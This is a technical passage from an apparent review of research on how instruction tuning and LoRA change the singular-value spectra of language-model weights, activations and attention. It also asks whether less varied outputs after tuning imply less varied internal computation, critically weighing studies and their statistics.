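Tuning also changed the singular vectors. He and Cao calculated $Q_u=U_{\text{base}}^\top U_{\text{tuned}}$ and $Q_v=V_{\text{base}}^\top V_{\text{tuned}}$, which give the similarity of every old vector to every new one. The two were nearly equal, so the left and right vectors had rotated together. With the common factor, this gives

$$W_{\text{tuned}}\approx (U_{\text{base}}Q)\,(\alpha\Sigma_{\text{base}})\,(V_{\text{base}}Q)^\top .$$

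He and Cao conclude that the shared rotation $Q$ encodes the core of what the model learned in tuning. There is a more ordinary explanation. Suppose that a group of singular values all equal $\sigma$. Rotating both sets of vectors by the same $Q$ then has no effect on the matrix:

$$(UQ)(\sigma I)(VQ)^\top=\sigma\,U QQ^\top V^\top=\sigma\,UV^\top .$$

A large weight matrix has many singular values that are almost equal. A slight update can therefore turn their vectors a long way, but it must turn both sets together, because the matrix itself has hardly changed. A first-order calculation gives the size of the effect. For two directions with singular values $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, and an update with no special structure, the rotation that the left and right vectors share is larger than the difference between their rotations by a factor of roughly

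$$\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{|\sigma_i-\sigma_j|}.$$

For singular values of 1.00 and 1.01, that is about 200. Almost any small update should produce matching rotations, so the finding probably means that tuning changed the weights only slightly. This would also explain why He and Cao did not find as close a match between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose weights differ much more.

Other results fit this reading. The largest singular values tend to lie far apart, so their vectors should be hard to turn, and He and Cao report that these vectors rotated least. Yu and colleagues found the same in 18 language models from the BERT family, which others had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The leading singular vectors stayed closely aligned with the pretrained ones, and the alignment was weaker for vectors with smaller singular values and in deeper layers. The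 leading vectors moved little mainly because the largest singular value of the update was usually small compared with that of the pretrained matrix. In a few cases the update was as large as the pretrained matrix, but it pointed along the same leading direction and so strengthened it.

Yu and colleagues argue that the stability of singular vectors also depends on whether the task makes sense. When they fine-tuned a small image model on randomly shuffled labels, its singular vectors drifted much faster than with the true labels. But memorising random labels may require larger changes to the weights, so this experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

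### Tests that break the scaling or the rotation

To check how well the common factor describes each tuned model's singular values, He and Cao replaced them with the base model's, multiplied by a rounded factor such as 0.9. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 85.1 per cent before the replacement and 85.6 after. The other three instruction-tuned models' scores changed by half a point or less. Across all four tests, the largest change for any instruction-tuned model was a fall of about 4.5 points, on difficult science questions. The small departures from a constant ratio therefore seem to have little effect on performance.

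As a control, He and Cao used the singular values of Qwen2.5-1.5B instead, and accuracy fell to zero on every test. They take this as evidence that the shape of the spectrum is essential. However, those singular values were also 27 to 37 per cent smaller on average. He and Cao did not correct for this, so the change in either size or shape could have caused the drop.

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Diffract*. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 models on specialised text and, like He and Cao, found that they could restore the old singular values without hurting accuracy on GSM8K. They then shuffled one model's singular values among its singular vectors. Shuffling leaves a matrix's spectrum, and hence its effective rank, unchanged, yet the model's quality dropped almost to zero. Shuffling only the bulk of the spectrum did no significant harm. The result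 counts against premise 3 as applied to weights, because it shows that a working matrix and a useless one can have identical spectra.

He and Cao also tested the rotation by replacing the tuned singular vectors on one side of the attention matrices with the base model's and keeping the tuned ones on the other. Accuracy again fell to zero. When they rebuilt the missing rotation from the other side, the tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recovered to about 84 per cent on GSM8K. Recovery was less reliable in the feed-forward matrices, where the same model reached 84.5 or 61.5 per cent depending on which side they rebuilt, and one version of the 14B reasoning model never produced usable output.

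Turning only one side changes $\sigma UV^\top$ into $\sigma UQV^\top$, which can be very different from both the base matrix and the tuned one. The collapse shows that each left vector must stay paired with its right vector, but that would also be true of a model that had learned nothing in tuning. It therefore does not show that the model stores in $Q$ what it learned during tuning.

### What an unchanged spectrum leaves open

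The smallest singular values may affect a model's performance more than they affect the effective rank. Borodin and colleagues cite earlier work in which small singular values helped to preserve performance on difficult tasks, so fluctuations at the end of the spectrum may not be harmless. On some simple sentence-classification tasks, however, Yu and colleagues could remove over 90 per cent of the singular vectors from fine-tuned language models, starting with the weakest, with negligible loss.

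A larger gap is that He and Cao measured the matrices one at a time, while an attention head's computation depends on the product of its value and output matrices and the product of its query and key matrices. The spectrum of a product also depends on how the two matrices are aligned. Suppose each has singular values 1 and 0.1. If the strong direction of one feeds into the strong direction of the other, the product has singular values 1 and 0.01 and an effective rank of 1.06. If the strong direction feeds into the weak one, both singular values are 0.1 and the effective rank is 2. Rotations could therefore change the diversity of a head's computation without changing the spectrum of any individual matrix. A big effect seems unlikely because the leading vectors rotate so little, but settling the question would require measuring the spectra of the products.

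The detailed figures come from four base models of at most 14 billion parameters, all from the Qwen and Llama families, and none of the comparisons isolates DPO. He and Cao conclude from their heat maps that SFT and reinforcement learning have essentially the same effect on weights. Yet Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of activations rises under SFT and DPO and falls under RLVR. If both are right, training stages differ in their effect on activations in a way that weight spectra don't show.

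Finally, rescaling the query and key matrices can change the model's behaviour without changing their effective rank, because it makes attention sharper or flatter.

### Heads change unequally

A figure for a whole matrix can hide differences between attention heads, so Borodin and colleagues looked at each head separately. They continued pretraining OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on mathematics, program code, instructions, or plain text like that of the original pretraining. They then measured how closely each head's left singular vectors matched those from before the continued pretraining.

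The spectra hardly changed in any of these runs, but the vectors rotated. They rotated more when the model was trained on mathematics or instructions than on plain text. In models pretrained on trillions of tokens, a few heads changed a great deal. Some of these heads changed regardless of the new training text, while others changed mainly with one kind of text. In a 1B model pretrained on only 20 billion tokens, the change was spread much more evenly across the heads.

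The agreement score can make a head look heavily altered after a small update if the head's spectrum has peaks, where many singular values are almost equal and vectors turn easily. Borodin and colleagues found that the vectors that turned most lay near such peaks. Comparing the same head after training on mathematics and after training on plain text largely avoids this problem, because both runs start from the same spectrum.

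They also tested whether the changes mattered by returning heads to their pretrained state one after another, ranked by how much more each had changed under the specialised text than under plain text. In the 7B model trained on mathematics, they could restore up to 60 per cent of heads without a significant loss on GSM8K, and restoring about 15 per cent raised accuracy by up to 4 per cent. In the released 32B model, even restoring every head raised accuracy. Much of the change in attention was unnecessary for the mathematics, and some of it lowered accuracy.

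This is mildly reassuring about diversity. If most heads can return to their pretrained weights without hurting performance, training did not need to make them all serve one purpose. But the evidence is indirect, because agreement measures how far a head has moved from its own starting point, and two heads could each move a short way and end up more alike. Continued pretraining on instructions also differs from SFT. Borodin and colleagues kept the pretraining setup and trained on 10 to 20 billion tokens, and they list the spectral effects of SFT and reinforcement learning as future work.

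### A low-rank update does not make a low-rank model

So far the tuning could change every weight freely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper and widely used method, restricts the change by design. It freezes the pretrained matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W_{\text{tuned}}=W_{\text{base}}+BA .$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 $W_{\text{base}}$ has about 16.8 million entries. If $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers. The update $BA$ then acts along at most 16 directions, so premise 1 is literally true of it.

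It doesn't follow that the tuned model has few directions. Adding a matrix of rank $r$ can lower the rank of another by at most $r$, so a full-rank base matrix still has at least 4,080 directions after tuning. A standard inequality limits the rest of the spectrum too:

$$\sigma_{i+r}(W_{\text{base}})\le\sigma_i(W_{\text{tuned}})\le\sigma_{i-r}(W_{\text{base}}).$$

With $r=16$, each tuned singular value lies between the base values 16 places above and below it in the ranking, except at the ends, where only one of these limits applies. The 16 smallest values can fall to zero, which hardly affects the effective rank, and the 16 largest can grow without limit.

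That second possibility is how LoRA could reduce spectral diversity. If all 4,096 singular values equal 1 and the update makes 16 of them ten times as large, the effective rank falls to about 3,890. If the update makes them a hundred times as large, the effective rank falls to about 1,550.

In 2024, Shuttleworth and colleagues reported in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that matrices tuned with LoRA had gained new dominant singular vectors, called intruder dimensions, that were nearly perpendicular to all the pretrained ones. Full fine-tuning mostly did not create them, even when it gave similar scores on the new task. Models with intruder dimensions also forgot more of what they had learned in pretraining. A new dominant direction lowers the effective rank noticeably only if it is very strong, so the finding is better evidence of interference with old abilities than of a general loss of directions.

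Two studies from 2026, one by He and Cao and the other by Yu and colleagues, support the claim about full fine-tuning. Both found that the leading pretrained vectors survive it, which leaves little room for new vectors among the leading ones. Neither study measured the spectra of LoRA-tuned models. Yu and colleagues did compare scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. DeBERTa-v3 averaged 88.6 with one form of LoRA and 88.3 with full fine-tuning, but similar scores don't show whether the weights changed in the same way.

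Yu and colleagues also tried an update that stays inside the pretrained directions. In four feed-forward matrices, they froze $U$ and $V$ and trained only the block of $\Sigma$ that connects the 300 strongest directions. This update trained 0.2 per cent of the model's parameters and scored 86.7. Because the block has off-diagonal entries, it can also rotate the leading vectors among themselves, although Yu and colleagues present it as reweighting a fixed set of directions. A very restricted update can therefore come fairly close to full fine-tuning on such tasks, with most of the model's weights unchanged from pretraining.

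Updates from unrestricted training can be far from low-rank. Borodin and colleagues removed the weakest directions from the update that continued pretraining on mathematics had made to each matrix, leaving the pretrained matrix intact. In the 1B model, removing 30 per cent of the update's singular values lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about a tenth. Removing 50 per cent in the 7B model and 70 per cent in the 13B model caused no clear drop. Each feed-forward update in the 7B model still had about 2,000 directions after this, compared with 16 in the LoRA example. But this high-rank update barely changed the model's spectrum, while an update with 16 directions can make the spectrum much less even if it is strong enough.

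## What instruction tuning does to activations and attention

Tuning can change the spectra of a model's activations even when it barely changes the spectra of its weights, because activations also depend on how each weight matrix aligns with its inputs. Activations narrow if the matrix amplifies the directions in which its inputs already vary most, and widen if it amplifies the others. The rotations that tuning causes could change this alignment, and small effects in each layer might add up over dozens of layers. Premise 2 therefore needs separate tests on activations and attention patterns.

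### One model through three stages

Li and colleagues computed RankMe for the last layer's activations at checkpoints of a single model, Tülu 3.1, as it went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Tülu 3.1 is an assistant with 8 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI made from the base model Llama 3.1. RankMe rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. The decay exponent moved the opposite way, so the two indices are consistent.

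For this model, premise 2 is therefore false for SFT and DPO but true for RLVR. Whether the finished assistant has a more or less even spectrum than Llama 3.1 depends on the sizes of the three changes, but Li and colleagues base their conclusions only on the direction of each change.

Li and colleagues explain each stage differently, and they link the rise in RankMe under SFT to memorisation. When a model trains on one example, its answers to other examples usually change too. If these side effects are small, the model is learning each example more or less separately, and it may need extra directions to keep the examples apart. They suggest that SFT works like this, but they infer it partly from the rise in RankMe, so it is a hypothesis about the cause of the rise and not independent evidence for it. They also tested how well SFT models perform on unfamiliar kinds of data, though with a different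 base model.

For DPO they point to the form of the loss. If $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, then

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l}}.$$

The right-hand side is a contrastive loss, which trains a network to pick out a matching example from non-matching ones. Here there is only one non-matching example. Earlier work on image models found that representations spread over more directions as contrastive training continues, because the network keeps learning new features that separate the examples. The parallel with DPO is suggestive but loose, because each score is a single number. A model could in principle lower the DPO loss along one direction, by moving every preferred response one way and every rejected response the other, so the form of the loss does not guarantee that RankMe will rise. The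 observed rise may mean that what makes a response better varies from prompt to prompt.

They suggest that RLVR refines the model's activations toward directions that earn reward, strengthening methods the model already has and reducing its exploration of alternatives. This is consistent with an objective that doesn't reward variety, and with their finding that the RLVR model did worse than its predecessor when both had many attempts at each problem.

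Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. The three stages differ in data as well as in objective, and they always came in the same order. SFT and DPO had already made the spectrum more even before RLVR began, so the fall during RLVR might partly reverse that change. Applying RLVR directly to the base model, or to the SFT model, would help to test this. The paper also gives a simple mathematical model in which effective rank rises and then falls during pretraining. The fall occurs only if some tokens are much more common than others and the activations have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Both conditions still hold during SFT, yet RankMe rose, so the mathematical model does not by itself predict whether tuning will raise or lower effective rank.

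### SFT layer by layer

RankMe in the last layer may not represent the rest of the network. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared every layer of five matched pairs of base and tuned models: OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. They chose these models because the tuned versions had gone through SFT but no later training stage, which is unusual among open models. The inputs came from seven benchmarks, including school mathematics, programming problems and Wikipedia text. For most measures, they averaged each layer's activations over all tokens in a text, which gave one vector per layer for each text.

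They first used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar the activations of the two models in each pair were. CKA compares the similarities between texts in one model with those in the other, and equals 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and then dropped to about 0.94 in the last layer. The average activation vector moved by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 in the final five. SFT therefore mainly changed the final layers, and even there the activations kept most of their structure.

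By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that the effective rank curves for the base and SFT models remained "remarkably synchronized" from layer to layer. In both, effective rank was highest in the middle layers and fell sharply in roughly the last fifth. For OLMo2-13B, it fell from about 0.05 to below 0.01. These values are presumably fractions of the maximum, since an effective rank cannot be less than 1. The base models already narrow near the output, so SFT does not cause the narrowing.

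Zhao and colleagues also measure matrix entropy, both across a collection of texts and across the tokens within a single text. In its standard form, matrix entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank, so it is not really separate evidence.

Taken at face value, the synchronised curves contradict premise 2 for SFT. They are also hard to reconcile with the rise that Li and colleagues saw. The discrepancy may arise because Li and colleagues subtract the average vector before computing the spectrum, while Zhao and colleagues define effective rank on uncentred activations. Without centring, a large component that all texts share can hide changes in the other components.

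Suppose that the shared component accounts for 90 per cent of the total and the rest is spread evenly over 100 directions. The uncentred effective rank is then about 2.19. If tuning halves the number of other directions to 50, the effective rank falls by only 7 per cent, to 2.05. This drop would be easy to miss on a graph where the index changes fivefold between layers. The last layers probably have such a component, since their largest singular value exceeds 500 while the effective rank collapses. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic loss of directions than against a moderate one. The studies also used different texts, and one averaged over tokens while the other used only the last token.

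The late layers are a plausible place for tuning to act. When Zhao and colleagues used each layer's activations to predict the next token directly, accuracy for OLMo2-32B stayed below 5 per cent through the first 50 layers, then rose to 60 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, within the last 14. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the models and measured how much the attention weights changed. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the final one.

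These larger changes in late layers may not be what makes tuning useful. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5 per cent on GSM8K when LoRA was applied to a single segment of middle layers, and 28 per cent when it was applied to the whole network. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions of OLMo2-13B. Swapping the first or last fifth lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.001 or 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. They see a pattern in these differences, but they are small enough to be noise. Zhao and colleagues attribute their small size to the similarity of the two models' representations.

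The measured effect of tuning depends on the texts as well as the depth. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* compares models by their nearest neighbours. For each text, it finds the 10 others with the most similar activations at the last token, then counts how many of the 10 two models have in common. By this measure, Gemma-2-9B and its tuned version were similar on web pages but differed in their late layers on instructions. A researcher who tested only web pages could therefore conclude that tuning had changed very little. But this measure doesn't show how many directions a model uses. Tuning could change the neighbours without removing any directions, or remove many weak directions and leave the neighbours the same.

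### Eight matched pairs

Most people use assistants whose training went beyond SFT. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Nelson Guda compared eight such models with their base versions: two each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, plus Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B. The prompts were 14 questions, each worded 16 ways, with one-token answers such as "Yes" or "B".

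Guda divides the residual stream according to how it relates to the model's next prediction. The steps, for a given layer, are:

1. Find the token that the model predicts after the prompt, and take the stored vector with which the model scores that token. This is the prediction direction. Remove the part of the activations that lies along it.
2. In what remains, find the directions along which the prompts differ most. Keep the top $k_D$ of them, where $k_D$ is the participation ratio of the remainder, rounded to a whole number. These directions form a region called D.
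3. Remove D and repeat the second step to get another small region, S.
4. Call everything else F. It has thousands of directions, most of them with little variance.

The number $k_D$ fell in seven of the eight pairs. The exception was Gemma 27B, whose base version Guda describes as spectrally degenerate. Values ranged from 2 to 18 in the base models and from 4 to 8 in the tuned models.

A sign test shows how surprising this would be if tuning were equally likely to raise or lower $k_D$. The probability of a split at least as uneven as seven to one, in either direction, is

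$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8}=\frac{18}{256}\approx 0.07.$$

This is slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The value is also too low, because the test assumes independent pairs, but models from one developer share data and methods. If each developer counts once, Gemma is a tie and the other three all show a fall, which gives a $p$ of 0.25.

The fall in $k_D$ is evidence that the residual stream as a whole varies along fewer directions on these prompts, although Guda presents it as a narrowing of the region closest to the prediction. The measure $k_D$ is the participation ratio of everything except the prediction direction. In the tuned models, that direction lies at about 84 degrees to the main axes of this variation, so removing it should take away little of the leading variance.

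Guda also reports the participation ratio within D, which shows no systematic shift. For the rest of the residual stream, the paper emphasises a measure of how tightly the activations cluster. By that measure, tuning left S nearly unchanged and did not change F at all. But the paper's figures show a clear change in F's participation ratio. The table sets them side by side, averaged over five depths.

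| Model | D, base | D, tuned | F, base | F, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.9 | 4.0 | 47.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 9B | 3.6 | 4.7 | 38.3 | 34.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.6 | 4.7 | 54.7 | 44.0 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 7.2 | 5.0 | 63.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 5.3 | 3.7 | 53.8 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 5.4 | 3.8 | 60.2 | 33.0 |
| Llama 70B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 54.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.9 | 4.3 | 64.1 | 42.5 |

In D, the participation ratio rose in three pairs and fell in five. In F, it fell in all eight, and the average dropped 23 per cent, from 54.6 to 42.0. A sign test on the F result gives $p = 0.008$, or $p = 0.125$ if each developer counts once. The drop in F is the most consistent support for premise 2 in any of the activation studies, though Guda does not discuss it.

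The fall in F should not count as a second, independent result, because some of it may follow from the fall in $k_D$. Guda measures F after removing D and S. When $k_D$ is smaller, the procedure removes fewer of the strongest directions, so more of the large variances stay in F and make its spectrum less even. The values also vary a good deal with depth. For the base version of Mistral 7B, the standard deviation across the five depths was 28, more than twice the difference between the two versions.

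The narrowing may have a harmless cause, because the prompts are 16 wordings of each of 14 questions. After tuning, different wordings of the same question produced more similar activations, relative to other questions. Guda measured the separation between questions within D by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. It rose in all eight pairs, from a range of 0.47–1.35 in the base models to 1.55–1.91 in the tuned ones. The distance to near neighbours, as a share of the average distance between prompts, fell from 0.31–0.40 to 0.21–0.27. If all wordings of a question gave identical activations, the prompts would form only 14 points, which can differ along at most 13 directions. A model whose activations depend on a question's meaning and not its wording should therefore use fewer directions on these prompts. Tuning does remove variation, but the model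 could lose this variation without losing any ability.

The choice of prompts also affected the results more than tuning did. In Guda's ten tuned models, the participation ratio within D averaged 13.6 on story openings, which a model can continue in many ways, and 4.0 on the questions. Tuning lowered the average over the eight pairs only from 4.9 to 4.3. The published comparison with base models covers only the questions, so it doesn't show whether tuning narrows activations on open-ended text.

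D is also hard to compare between the base and tuned models in a pair because the prediction direction depends on the token each model predicts. After a question, the base model may produce a line break or another question where the tuned model answers "Yes", and the region nearest the prediction would then be in a different place for each model.

Much of what Guda describes existed before tuning. The base models had the same division into a few tightly clustered directions near the prediction and a much larger, flatter remainder. In a side result from 40 prompts, the length of the activation vectors varied about 25 per cent more in the tuned Llama 8B than in its base version, which Guda takes as consistent with greater diversity after tuning. But this result covers only one pair of models, and length is only one of the thousands of ways activations can vary.

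### Connectivity of attention

Noël gives the clearest evidence that tuning changes the spectrum of attention. Average algebraic connectivity was 0.472 in six base models and 0.383 in eight tuned models. The 95 per cent interval for the difference of 0.089 runs from 0.003 to 0.177, which barely excludes zero.

The two groups differ in size, and their models are not matched in pairs. The paper does not list the members of either group. Noël names both a base and a tuned version only for the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The Qwen 2.5 models appear only in tuned form, and Mistral 7B appears as a base model in one appendix and a tuned model in another. The difference between the groups could therefore come from which model families are in each.

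Connectivity varies widely between model families. On English sentences, Noël reports about 0.80 for the Llama models but 0.12 and 0.15 for the two Qwen 2.5 models. If the group averages cover English sentences and the tuned group includes both Qwen models, leaving them out would raise the tuned average from 0.383 to 0.466 and almost eliminate the difference from the base models. For Microsoft's Phi-2, Noël reports an English connectivity of 0.20 to 0.30 in one table and 0.94 in another, perhaps for different layers. If Phi-2 is one of the six base models, the choice between these values would change the base average by about 0.11, more than the difference between the groups.

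The interval looks too narrow for a comparison of 14 such varied models. Noël's English values for individual models have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so an interval that treated each model as one observation would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. The reported interval could be right if averaging over ten languages makes the models' values much more alike. Otherwise, the bootstrap (which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data) must have resampled something other than whole models, such as sentences. The interval would then show how precisely Noël measured these particular models, not whether tuning generally lowers connectivity.

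The paper also reports its sample size inconsistently, giving 200 sentence pairs per language in the main text and one appendix but 20 in another appendix. If the pairs are independent, sampling error would be about 3.2 times smaller with 200 than with 20. The number of models is the more serious limit, whichever count is correct. Noël acknowledges that other differences between checkpoints may contribute to the effect and calls it "alignment-associated" rather than strictly causal.

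A real fall in connectivity would still give premise 2 little support, because connectivity is a single eigenvalue and doesn't measure how even the spectrum is. Spectral entropy would be closer to what the premise requires, but the group comparison includes only connectivity. The inputs were single sentences such as "The author translated the account", so the result also provides little evidence about how attention behaves when a tuned model receives an instruction. Noël's other main result is a sharp loss of connectivity on English sentences in the passive voice. It concerns two versions of Phi-3 and is better evidence about robustness than about tuning in general.

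### Evidence of little change in attention and circuits

Another result in Noël's paper suggests that tuning preserves much of a model's attention structure. Noël sorted models into families by their smoothness in the second layer, which indicates how much activations differ between tokens that attend strongly to each other. Using thresholds fixed in advance, Noël classified all four held-out checkpoints correctly. These included base and tuned models, so tuning had evidently not moved any of the tuned ones out of their family's range. The ranges are broad, so smaller changes could have gone unnoticed.

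Studies of circuits have not found a general loss either. Zhao and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 as evidence that SFT changes how confident a model is in its answers, not where it stores facts. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that tuned models pay more attention to the words of an instruction. This change could make an attention spectrum more or less even, depending on how the model attended before. The case studies in *Model Medicine* found effects that varied from circuit to circuit.

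Borodin and colleagues came closest to testing individual heads by returning many of them to their pretrained state, but their models had not gone through ordinary SFT. None of these studies measured the effective rank of attention patterns in matched pairs. The studies make a large, uniform change in attention unlikely, but all of them could have missed a moderate fall in spectral diversity.

### Which objects and stages fit premise 2

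For activations, RLVR is the only single training stage with direct evidence for premise 2, and that evidence comes from one model. In the same model, the results for SFT and DPO contradict the premise. The five SFT pairs also count against it, but less strongly because the uncentred index is insensitive. Among finished assistants, Guda's eight pairs support the premise on short questions with one-token answers. For attention, there is no good evidence from matched pairs for or against the premise.

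Mistral 7B gives some reason to doubt that these results differ because SFT widens the activations and later reinforcement learning narrows them by more. Zhao and colleagues included this model because its first tuned version had only SFT. If Guda used that version, the participation ratio of F fell from 54.7 to 44.0 after SFT alone, although one pair is weak evidence given the variation between depths.

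The prompts are a more likely explanation. When a test repeats 14 questions in 16 wordings, a model can lose directions by treating the wordings alike. More varied text has fewer repetitions to treat alike, and SFT may add directions as the model learns to distinguish new kinds of request. Running both Guda's questions and more varied text through the Tülu checkpoints would show whether the stage or the prompts matter more.

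## Why less varied answers do not prove less varied computation

The best-documented loss of diversity is in what tuned models write. A tuned model that answers the same question ten times will usually repeat itself more than its base model would. This repetition does not prove that the computation behind the answers has also become less varied. If it did, answers would be the easiest evidence for premise 1, because anyone can collect them without access to weights or activations.

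### Repeated answers to one question

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers from Qwen3-14B and ten from its base model for each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The base model averaged 9.26 groups per question, close to the maximum of ten, while the tuned model averaged 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 28.5 per cent of questions for the tuned model and 1 per cent for the base model.

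The losses were much smaller in two other families, Zephyr and Tülu 3. Zephyr is a chat model made from Mistral 7B by SFT and then DPO, and Tülu 3 is closely related to the Tülu 3.1 model whose activations Li and colleagues measured.

| Average groups in ten answers | Base | After SFT | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 9.26 | not released | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
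| Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

For Tülu 3, the difference between the base and finished models was not statistically significant. Liu blames DPO for the narrowing in Zephyr, because questions with a single group became more common mainly at that stage. But SFT and DPO each lowered the average number of groups by about 0.6, so SFT seems to have contributed as much.

The gap for Qwen also depends on the length of the answers, which Liu capped at 40 tokens. In a check on 50 questions, raising the cap to 200 tokens increased the tuned model's average from 3.02 groups to 8.30, partly because longer texts overlap less by this measure. The share of questions with a single group fell from 32 to 8 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 33.5 per cent for 200 questions at the same length. The definition of "the same answer" matters too. On the full set of 790 questions, the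 tuned model's answers formed a single group for 40 per cent of questions when grouped by shared characters and for 79 per cent when grouped by similarity of meaning.

In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on hard mathematics problems, with up to 32 answers per problem. They measured variety with the Vendi score, the effective rank formula applied to a matrix of similarities between answers. Base models scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions in all three families tested (Qwen, OLMo and Nemotron). RLVR had no consistent effect. The RLVR model's answers were more varied than the instruction-tuned model's in the Qwen family, and about as varied or slightly less varied in the OLMo family. When the researchers scored correct and incorrect answers separately, the incorrect ones accounted for much of the base models' variety, so a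 tuned model can lose output diversity by making fewer kinds of mistake.

Results on wording are mixed. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, asked three matched pairs of base and tuned models for five explanations of each answer on three multiple-choice tests. The explanations became more similar to one another after tuning in all nine combinations of model and test, but the share of distinct word pairs fell in six and rose in three. When the comparison was limited to questions where both models chose the same answer, and explanations were cut to equal length, this share rose by about 0.05 for Mistral and Llama and hardly changed for Qwen, yet the five explanations were still more alike after tuning. Tuned models can thus use a richer vocabulary while repeating themselves more.

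### Random numbers and stated distributions

A model may repeat its answer to an ordinary question because that answer is correct. A request for a random number avoids this problem, since no number is a better answer than another. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability that a model would write each integer from 1 to 30 and then stop. In all 15 matched pairs, the probabilities were less even after tuning. Ansari measured unevenness by the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make all 30 numbers equally likely. It rose from 0.145 to 0.260 in SmolLM2-1.7B, the smallest change, and from 0.135 to 0.966 in Gemma 3 4B, the largest. The tuned Gemma gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. These probabilities come directly from the models, so neither sampling error nor a decoding setting can explain the result.

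Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to answer according to a given distribution, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. They ran five such tasks 200 times each and measured the total variation distance between the models' answers and the target distribution. From base to instruction-tuned model, the average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. On the 70/30 task, however, the tuned Llama came closer to the target than its base model did.

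Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo 2 7B through its training stages. The distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. As a control, they tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of the Qwen base model with continued pretraining on trillions of non-instruction tokens. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. So further training alone does not cause the problem, but a single control cannot show which part of instruction tuning does.

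The base and tuned models in these comparisons saw different prompt formats, because base models need worked examples to follow a request. Jang and colleagues removed that difference by interpolating between the two sets of weights:

$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model, $\alpha=1$ gives the tuned model, and $\alpha=1.25$ goes a quarter further in the same direction. Every version received the same prompt. The table shows the distance from the target and the probability of the most likely answer, both averaged over the five tasks.

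| $\alpha$ | OLMo 2 to SFT: distance | OLMo 2 to SFT: top probability | Qwen2.5 to tuned: distance | Qwen2.5 to tuned: top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

The change in weights is therefore enough to make the answers less varied, and the variety falls gradually as the change gets larger. But the update covers the whole network, so the experiment does not show which part is responsible.

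### The step from answers to computation

These findings show that tuned models give less varied answers, and internal computation produces those answers. To conclude that the computation is also less varied, we must assume that answers cannot become less varied unless the computation does.

When a model answers the same prompt ten times, the activations that lead to the first token are the same every time, because the weights and the text are fixed. They produce one list of probabilities, and the answers differ only because a random draw picks different tokens from it. Output diversity therefore depends on how evenly the list spreads its probability. The effective rank of activations measures a different kind of variety, which is how much the activations differ between texts.

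A model's outputs can vary a lot while its computation varies little, and the reverse is also possible. A network that ignored its prompt and gave every token the same probability would have the greatest possible output diversity, even though its activations never changed. A network that did arithmetic perfectly would give only one answer to each sum, but it would need different activations for different sums.

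The variety of a model's answers and the variety of its activations become linked after the first token, because each sample then continues from different text. A tuned model that repeats itself will have less varied activations while it writes its own answers, because the text it is continuing is repetitive. A researcher who measured activations only on each model's own answers could mistake this for a loss of variety inside the network. To avoid this, the researcher should have the base and tuned models read the same text.

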